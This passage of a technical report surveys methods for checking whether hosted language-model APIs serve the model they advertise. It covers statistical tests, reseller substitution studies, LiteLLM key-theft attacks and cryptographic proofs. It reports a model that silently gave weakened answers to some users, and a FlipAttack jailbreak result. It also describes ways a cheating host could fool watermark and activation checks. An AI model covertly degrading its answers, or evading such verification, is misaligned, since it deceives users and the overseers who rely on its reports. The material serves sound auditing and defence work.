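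Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models, using a more cautious rule of this kind. They built mixtures in which a substitute answered 30% of requests. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and had a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. With the same $q$ of one half, the formula gives only 20 requests, a quarter as many. The average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because they were too hard to separate. Many of these pairs were closely related models, and a host that wants to save money unnoticed might well choose a substitute closely related to the model it names.

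IRIS can also estimate the share of a host's answers that come from a substitute model, with an error of about four percentage points if it already has data on that model. A client could use this estimate to check whether a host exceeds a disclosed limit on fallback models.

### Tests for closed models

A client who buys access to a closed model through an intermediary can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. The October 2026 relay test by Miao and colleagues uses five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of, for example, letters, numbers or colours. The client sends the intermediary each question 50 times and compares the choices with 1,000 stored answers from the official endpoint.

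The test computes a p-value for each of the five questions and combines them so that one small p-value can make the combined p-value small. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005. Averaging them would give 0.4, and the test would miss the difference.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. The test separated nearly every pair clearly, and for the four promised models whose costs they report, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. These figures are for full substitution under matching settings, so a client should expect worse results when an intermediary adds its own prompt or swaps the model for only some requests.

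*AgentProv* tries to avoid false alarms from added prompts by looking at a model's actions instead of its words. It offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. In the experiment with altered system prompts, this method raised one false alarm in 15 comparisons, far fewer than the other tests, though 15 comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It found no difference between nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter and the same models bought from OpenAI. The method is weak against partial substitution. In two trials, it missed a substitute that answered half the requests and one that answered 60%.

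Two further tests need little from the endpoint. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses requests for a single token each. Its data on 165 models cost less than $35 to collect. With about 120 requests, its equal error rate was 10.6%, meaning that false alarms and misses each occur about one time in nine at the threshold where they are equally common. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer, and compares the replies with those of a reference endpoint.

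| Test | What the client compares with | Size and cost of an audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 requests, under $1 | Flags honest hosts that add a prompt or change the format |
| RUT | Its own copy of the weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Misses most 8-bit versions |
| *API-TAIL* | Its own copy of the weights | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus local computing | Can miss an older release, and accepts quantization |
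| IRIS | Trusted endpoints for the promised model and possible substitutes | 80 requests in the main trial | Weak on closely related models |
| Relay test | The official endpoint | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048 | Changed settings can cause false alarms |
| *AgentProv* | A local copy or the official endpoint | 500 to 1,000 requests, under $1 | Can miss a substitute that answers half the requests |
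| *One Token Is Enough* | Stored answers from known models | About 120 one-token requests | Errs about one time in nine |

The best test depends on what the client suspects. If the host of an open model might be sending a few requests elsewhere, *API-TAIL* is the best supported, because TokenRhythm measured its false alarms on real hosts with unknown settings. A client that suspects an intermediary of completely replacing a closed model can use the relay test, which costs a few cents. None of these tests reliably detects 8-bit weights in small models.

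If any of these tests flags a host, the client has a reason to ask the host questions. Before asking, the client can check for a documented system prompt, an unexpected token count or a missing space, and repeat the test with a second reference if one is available.

All of these tests need a source that the client trusts. A client that buys a closed model directly from its developer has no second source to compare with, so it can only watch for changes or ask for proof from the host's hardware. Cai and colleagues considered hardware proof the most robust solution.

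## 2025 and 2026: cases in which clients got something else

In several well-documented cases between August 2025 and October 2026, clients of hosted models got something other than what they expected. Outside researchers established only one of these cases by testing endpoints. The others came to light through user complaints, someone's close reading of a long technical document, or malware that disrupted a researcher's computer. The causes range from faults the host did not know about to crime.

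### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only when they became more frequent towards the end of the month. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, describes three separate faults that overlapped in time.

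| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service | What clients got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September at the latest | Stray foreign characters, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Answers that sometimes left out the most probable token |

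Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once a conversation reached a wrong server, it usually stayed there, so one user could get many poor answers in a row while another noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

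Clients who used Sonnet 4 through other companies had fewer of their requests misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. A client could in principle have compared Anthropic's endpoint with Google's, but 200 independent requests to Anthropic in mid-August would have included only one or two misrouted ones on average, compared with 32 in the worst hour. Requests in the same conversation weren't independent, because they kept going to the same server, so one client's audit might have contained no bad answers and another's mostly bad ones.

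The other two faults affected only Anthropic's own service, on Google-designed chips called TPUs. A misconfigured speed optimization sometimes gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, had a subtler bug. Claude calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip handles 32-bit calculations faster. Two steps that should have given the same most probable token could then give different ones.

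A simplified example shows how the program can discard the most probable token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.4, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 16 bits, and the next, working in 32 bits, keeps only tokens that reach it. The top token's probability is 0.4 in 32 bits, which is below 0.4004, so the program discards it.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed tokens disappearing and added a workaround. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a second problem, which the workaround had masked, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.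 Anthropic replaced the method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's own tests had missed all of these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores hardly changed, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users' reports of specific odd answers helped the engineers isolate the faults.

Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that statement or the percentages. The account of the compiler bug is better supported, because Anthropic gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduces the bug, and they could have contradicted the company if its account were wrong.

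### Changed settings in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, programmers complained about Claude Code again. A senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money or moving scarce chips to its next model, Mythos. Anthropic denied both in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), but confirmed that it had changed how much Claude Code reasons by default.

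In late April, Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It had made three changes to Claude Code, and each had made the answers worse.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, which governs how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks, with slightly less intelligent answers. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic made high effort the default again on 7 April.

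Anthropic says that it explained the reasons for this change in a message in the program. Fortune reported on 14 April that many users complained that the company hadn't drawn attention to the change.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old conversations cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, after one such break, it cleared all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. Claude still had a record of what it had done but progressively lost the record of why, and it became forgetful and repeated itself.

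The same bug probably used up subscribers' allowances. Anthropic stores the processed form of a conversation so that it doesn't have to process it all again for the next request. Each time the program deleted reasoning, the stored form no longer matched, and the request took more processing. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Its engineers took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of their own sessions.

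On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After more complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Anthropic has not said how many people they affected, but it said that its API was unaffected. The problem was in the settings and instructions that Anthropic's own tool sent with each request, so programmers who sent requests straight to the model with their own settings would not have noticed it, and a statistical test of the API would not have detected it.

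Users were therefore right that the tool had got worse, and Anthropic now accepts this. Nobody has shown that the company lowered the effort level to save computing power. Lower effort uses less computing power, but it also gives faster answers and makes users' allowances last longer, which were the reasons Anthropic gave. Any of these three motives would explain the change, so the change alone can't show which of them mattered.

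Two lawsuits followed, and no source here reports that a court has upheld the allegations in either. Isabelo Pascual, a subscriber who wants to represent others in a class action, brought the one about degraded service in August 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), Pascual alleges that Anthropic kept charging full price while subscribers got less than they had paid for. The complaint relies partly on the problems that Anthropic had acknowledged. It also cites a separate change on 26 March that made subscribers reach their limits sooner at busy times on weekdays. The bug that cleared old reasoning began the same day, so a subscriber who reached a limit early could have trouble telling which had caused it.

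The other suit, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), dates from 14 June and concerns how much use subscribers got. Karl Kahn alleges that plans sold as "5x" and "20x" delivered far less than those multiples. Anthropic declined to comment for The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage*. Even if Kahn is right, clients could still have received the model they were promised.

### Answers weakened on purpose

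Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screened each request for topics such as cyberattacks and biology. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. API clients got a refusal with a reason, unless they had chosen to let another model answer.

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier language models differently. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less useful and did not tell the user. Willison reproduced the original passage, which lists three methods:

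- changing the prompt before the model reads it;
- adding steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small set of weights and leaves the rest alone.

Any of these alters the probabilities of the model's answers, so a client who sent such a request got something other than the ordinary Fable 5 under that name.

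Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent only their proportional share of all requests, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the responses they received. AI developers probably send more requests than most clients, which would lower the percentage, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

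The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company restricted this work because it worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already forbade clients to use Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop clients willing to break them.

In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to build. A hidden safeguard doesn't show them whether a rewording worked, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

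Honest researchers aren't notified either. If they ask for help with a training program and get a poor answer, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, the question was unclear, or a classifier misjudged the request, so they can't know to report a false alarm.

Critics had read about the measure on page 13 of the system card. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with pointing it out. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected that a model is "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without notifying its user, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

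Others objected to the restriction itself, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly.

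Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. From that week, flagged requests about building frontier models would go openly to Opus 4.8. On 11 June the company rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections. The restriction itself remained, and Willison wrote that it would have been much better to drop the whole category.

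An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the visible version. The classifiers for other topics were already oversensitive. Understanding AI reports that a user was moved to the weaker model just for asking "What is protein?"

The announced switch still has drawbacks for clients. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user did not write can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the older model until the user switches back. In three categories, including frontier model development, Anthropic charges for a blocked request even if the model has not produced any output. But it labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

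#### The effect on outside evaluations

Organisations that test models had to decide what counted as Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Artificial Analysis kept those answers in Fable 5's score.

Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's score on the overall index was nearly the same in both, at 75.14% with Opus's answers and 74.92% without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus's answers, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th without them. Opus supplied about two in five of the correct answers behind the higher score.

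*Agents' Last Exam*, which tests models on long practical tasks, reports results separately for each model. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. Where the safeguards diverted answers to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the difference between the models. The answers didn't mention the switches, and the testers could separate the results only because Claude Code had recorded each switch in a separate log.

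A silently weakened answer would have left no such record. Few general benchmarks ask a model to design training systems, so the hidden safeguard would probably have had little effect on most scores. It would have mattered most in tests of how well a model can help build other models, where a tester might have reported that Fable was less capable than it was.

### Resellers that don't say where their answers come from

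OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in some countries, including China, and students and small laboratories may be unable to afford their prices. Unofficial resellers sell to these clients. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, call these services shadow APIs. (A different group designed the IRIS test.) They define a shadow API as a service that uses its own accounts to sell access to closed models in places where the developer doesn't, and that doesn't document where it sends requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

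The trade depends on reselling tokens. A reseller holds keys, the passwords that identify a paying account, and uses them to send many buyers' requests. Official terms forbid this. Eleven of the 17 services in the study run on OneAPI or related open-source software, which manages a pool of keys, routes requests and retries any that fail. The same software can also switch a request to another model, so substitution takes little extra work.

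#### How researchers came to depend on them

The group started with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading conferences in 2024. It found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. It then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, looked for new addresses in that code, and repeated both steps until it found no more.

The search found 17 services and 187 research papers that had used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four services had closed by the time the group wrote up its results, so nobody can now check what answers they supplied.

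#### Twenty-four endpoints

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They bought access to the same eight models from each, 24 endpoints in all. To identify the models, they used LLMmap, a program that sends an endpoint specially chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the match was correct, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official endpoint.

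| Sold as | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As named | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As named |
| GPT-5-mini | As named | As named | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | As named |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | As named | As named | As named |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | As named | As named | As named |
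| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | As named | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As named | DeepSeek-Chat |

False alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. The group set up six endpoints of its own, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three in 3% of trials. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the claimed models would produce fewer than one false flag on average. Three endpoints are too few to establish the false-alarm rate for resellers in general, but LLMmap also correctly identified all eight models at the official endpoints.

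The individual matches are less certain than the total. In four cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that swap, so a mix-up between related models is a plausible explanation.

It is also doubtful that the two endpoints offered as GPT-5 were running GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On competition mathematics, they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, much closer than a model with 9 billion weights should come, as Zhang and colleagues note. LLMmap always reports the nearest model in its database, and in this case even the nearest was not a close match. The evidence that these endpoints differed from GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they were running GLM-4-9B.

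The evidence against service H's GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because its answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematics score was also much lower. When the group tested Qwen directly, it scored 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, so a buyer who checked only that score would have seen almost no difference. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3.33% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%. H charged 9% more than the official price for this endpoint.

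#### The medical questions

The largest drop in accuracy came from endpoints that had passed the identity test. On MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the American medical licensing exam, Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the three shadow APIs averaged 36.95%. On legal questions, the shadow APIs scored 40 to 43 points below the official endpoint.

One question described a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her case. In all three runs, the official endpoint selected the correct answer, which was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. All three resellers' endpoints selected the answer that she should be transferred only if the benefits outweighed the risks.

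LLMmap nevertheless identified the model at all three services as Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. They mention other possible causes, such as wrong settings, hidden changes to the prompt, or software that cut off long inputs. The three services' scores were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps the same supplier or the same default setting, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

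Other tests also missed large differences. At service A, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official endpoint on competition mathematics, although LLMmap matched it to the right model. Model Equality Testing found no difference on those problems. Clients who care about correct answers therefore need to measure accuracy on the kinds of questions they ask, as well as test the model's identity.

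The group also found no relation between an endpoint's price and how far its accuracy fell, though with only 24 endpoints it could have missed a moderate one. Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash.

#### What the study can say about fraud

Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches another. They state that the term describes only this mismatch, not the operator's intent. A reseller may itself have been sold a substitute by another reseller, or its software may switch models automatically after a failed request. The group didn't ask the services for an explanation, because contacting them might have changed their behaviour.

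The group also limits its findings about substitution to the three services it tested. It did not rerun the experiments in the 187 papers, so it has not shown that any of their results are wrong. But readers of those papers can't be sure which model produced the results.

This matters especially for safety research. FlipAttack disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 under this attack, while the resellers' endpoints scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller's endpoint would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was. In other tests, the resellers' endpoints made a model look less safe than it was.

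Some resellers now display badges saying their models have passed verification. A badge that the seller issues has the same weakness as a hash that the host reports. Zhang and colleagues recommend buying from the official source where possible. Researchers who can't do that should test the endpoint before and during an experiment and publish its address with their results.

### Compromised gateways

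A client can avoid resellers by running its own intermediary, such as the free software LiteLLM. LiteLLM gives a company's programs a single way to reach models from many providers, and it often stores the access keys for all of them. PyPI, the index from which programmers install Python software, records 15 to 20 million installations of LiteLLM in a typical week. Criminals put malicious code into LiteLLM twice in 2026.

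#### March

On 24 March a group called TeamPCP uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The group had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its builds, which exposed the credentials needed to publish. The altered versions collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed them and sent them to the attackers. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware seriously disrupted his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

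PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, during which users downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI runs the index and published a timeline, so its figure is probably more accurate. There would be fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often install the same software repeatedly.

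The wider damage became clearer in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, as reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

#### October

The October attack traces back to 27 May, when someone on the LiteLLM project put a file containing a master key in a public repository by mistake. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's analysis of what followed.

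On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter one of the project's internal systems and found a token that gave an owner's access to all its code. The attacker used that access to steal similar tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a particular device before it released a new version, but earlier in the week of the attack it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release one. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen identity to start a release and another to approve it.

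The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, and users downloaded it roughly 49,000 times. Copies packaged for Docker, another common way to install software, were available for about two and a half hours. The code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It also searched LiteLLM's database for the keys that clients use to pay model providers.

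A signature wouldn't have protected these clients. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. The signature correctly showed that the software came from that system, but by then the attacker controlled the system. Anyone who examined the Docker copy's build records closely could have noticed that the source was listed as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real project's name doesn't have.

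#### Stolen keys and altered answers

The published accounts of both attacks report stolen credentials but no case in which the attackers changed a prompt or an answer. A company could have had every key in its gateway stolen and still received genuine answers from the models it requested, so none of the statistical tests would have flagged the endpoint.

The thieves can use the keys themselves. About four and a half hours after the October release, the attacker was already testing which models the stolen AWS credentials gave access to. Running models on a victim's account is common enough to have a name, LLMjacking. The victim pays for the thief's requests and may hit its usage limits. Stolen access could also supply unofficial resellers, though Zhang and colleagues don't trace any of the 17 services they studied to stolen keys.

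The October version also loaded tools for running further code on the infected machine, and a gateway handles every prompt and answer in readable form, so an attacker could have altered answers. They could have sent selected requests to another model, or added a line to a program that the model had written, and left everything else alone. The lack of reported alterations is only weak evidence that none occurred. The investigators were looking mainly for stolen keys, and a client would need its own record of the original answers to find a small change.

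Security firms told affected clients to replace every key that the malware could have reached, because the attackers kept whatever they had copied even after a client installed a clean version. To avoid future attacks, PyPI recommends specifying the exact version of each package and waiting a few days before installing a new one. PyPI removed both sets of malicious versions within three hours, so a three-day wait would have kept them out. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises clients to install those immediately.

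## 2025 and 2026: evidence that the host itself supplies

A client that buys a closed model straight from its developer can't tell from the answers alone which model wrote them. The promised model could also have written almost anything a substitute writes, and only someone with the promised model's weights can calculate how likely it was to do so. Text-only tests avoid this problem by comparing the endpoint with a second source of the same model. Without a second source, the client needs the host to supply more than text.

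The host can let someone repeat the computation, attach a mathematical proof to the answer, or send a signed record from the chip that ran the model. These options differ greatly in the resources they require and in whom the client must still trust.

### Repeating the computation with the same random numbers

A host picks tokens using random numbers generated from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random numbers that follow. If the client chooses the seed, anyone with the model's weights can rerun the request with the same random numbers and should get almost the same answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this, called Token-DiFR.

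The test suits hosts that sample by the Gumbel-max method, as the popular serving program vLLM does. The model gives each token $i$ a raw score $\ell_i$. The host adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total,

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The noise is distributed so that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. A verifier with the same seed gets the same noise. If the verifier chooses $\hat{t}$ and the host returned $t^*$, the score for that position is $z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$, which is 0 when the two tokens match.

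For the model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, the raw scores could be 1.39 and 0. Suppose that at temperature 1 the seed produces noise of 0.20 for "Canberra" and 1.90 for "Sydney". The totals are 1.59 and 1.90, so an honest host returns "Sydney". A host with quantized weights might give "Canberra" a raw score of 1.75 instead, for a total of 1.95, and return "Canberra". That answer would look normal to anyone without the seed, because it is the more likely one. The verifier can use the seed to find that the answer should have been "Sydney", and records a gap of 0.31 (1.90 − 1.59).

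Rounding causes some gaps even when the host runs the promised model, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from trusted machines. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again would.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between host and verifier. The table gives results for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose answers differed most between honest machines. Each figure is an AUC, which here is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered set-up has a larger average gap than an honest batch.

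| Alteration | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored intermediate results cut to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest runs came from two types of graphics processor, whose outputs already differed by about as much. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change as well.

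The seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues let a host with quantized weights adjust its temperature until its text was, on average, exactly as probable as the real model's. A test based on average probability then did hardly better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

They also simulated a bug like the one in Anthropic's compiler. For one token in a hundred, the sampler picked at random from the most probable tokens instead of following the model's probabilities. When the sampler picked from the top two tokens on the Qwen model, the plain average of the gaps missed the bug, because 99% of the tokens were unaffected. An average that counted only the rarest, largest gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens.

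### Who can use recomputation

At temperature 0 the host makes no random choices, so a client with the weights can run the test today without any help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit weights, and SiliconFlow's to those of the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference.

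A dishonest host could serve the right model only for requests at temperature 0. To check ordinary traffic, the client needs a host that accepts seeds and discloses how it samples. vLLM accepts a seed with each request, and Karvonen and colleagues have published software that adds their test to vLLM. They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers.

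The bigger obstacle is that the verifier needs the weights to rerun the model, and clients of Claude or GPT-6 don't have them. The developer could use the test to look for faults on its own servers or on those of a cloud company that hosts its model, but its clients would have to trust the developer's report of the result.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, requires a little more from the host. While producing each answer, a model computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The host sends a compact code for the 128 largest activations in the last layer, along with their positions. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the activations match, allowing for rounding.

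Karvonen and colleagues designed a competing method, Activation-DiFR. The host and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random table. Each multiplies its activations by the table to get a much shorter list, and then they compare the two lists. This multiplication, called a random projection, roughly preserves the distance between lists.

Activations reveal a change even when it doesn't alter the chosen token, so these methods need far less text. Activation-DiFR recognised 4-bit weights from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token from the host to detect 8-bit storage of intermediate results on Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 0.63. On the Qwen model, with different hardware on each side, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

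Both methods confirm that the promised model produces these activations when given this text, but unlike Token-DiFR, they don't confirm that it generated the text. A host could generate an answer with any model, then run it through the promised model and send genuine activations. This wouldn't save the host money, since it still has to run the promised model, but an intruder could use this method to plant a false answer.

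### Marks in the reasoning summary

In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose SUMMARK, a method that lets an outside auditor see a closed model once, before the service opens, and work from public text afterwards. It uses the summaries of hidden reasoning that many services now show beside the answer.

For each model, the auditor chooses a secret set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. Later the auditor counts how many tokens in a published summary belong to the secret set. If the count is $C$, the score is

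$$Z = \frac{C - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. If genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 55 secret tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 32 scores −4.6 and fails.

On small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, SUMMARK detected 99.9% of substituted summaries about mathematics, 100% of those about programming and 97.5% of those about general problems, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The add-on hardly affected the answers.

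Rewriting the summary weakens the mark. After a bilingual rewrite, detection on the mathematics problems fell to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A cheating host can also train a substitute model to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the imitations passed.

The method also checks only the summary, and a host can use different models for the summary and the answer. Anthropic, for example, discloses that a separate model summarises Claude's reasoning. For such a service, a passing score would identify only the summarising model.

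### Proofs that keep the weights hidden

SafetyNets let a client check a proof of each answer in 2017, but the client had to know the weights. Newer systems remove that condition with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the general procedure. In practice it has three steps:

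1. The host publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. For each request, the host computes the answer and a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that input.
3. The client checks the proof against the commitment, its own input and the answer it received.

The host can't use other weights without breaking the cryptography, and the client doesn't have to trust a chip maker or an auditor.

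SafetyNets had to replace ReLU with squaring, but current systems handle such steps with tables. The host and client agree on a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the host proves that each pair it used appears there. One method, LogUp, gives every pair a number. Let $a_i$ be the pairs the host used, $t_j$ the rows of the table, and $m_j$ the number of times the host claims to have used row $j$. The host must show that

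$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha - a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\alpha - t_j}$$

at a random point $\alpha$ that it couldn't predict. If the table has rows 1, 2 and 3 and the host used 3, 1 and 3, both sides equal $2/(\alpha-3) + 1/(\alpha-1)$. If the host used a false pair numbered 7, the left side contains $1/(\alpha-7)$, and no row of the table can supply a matching term.

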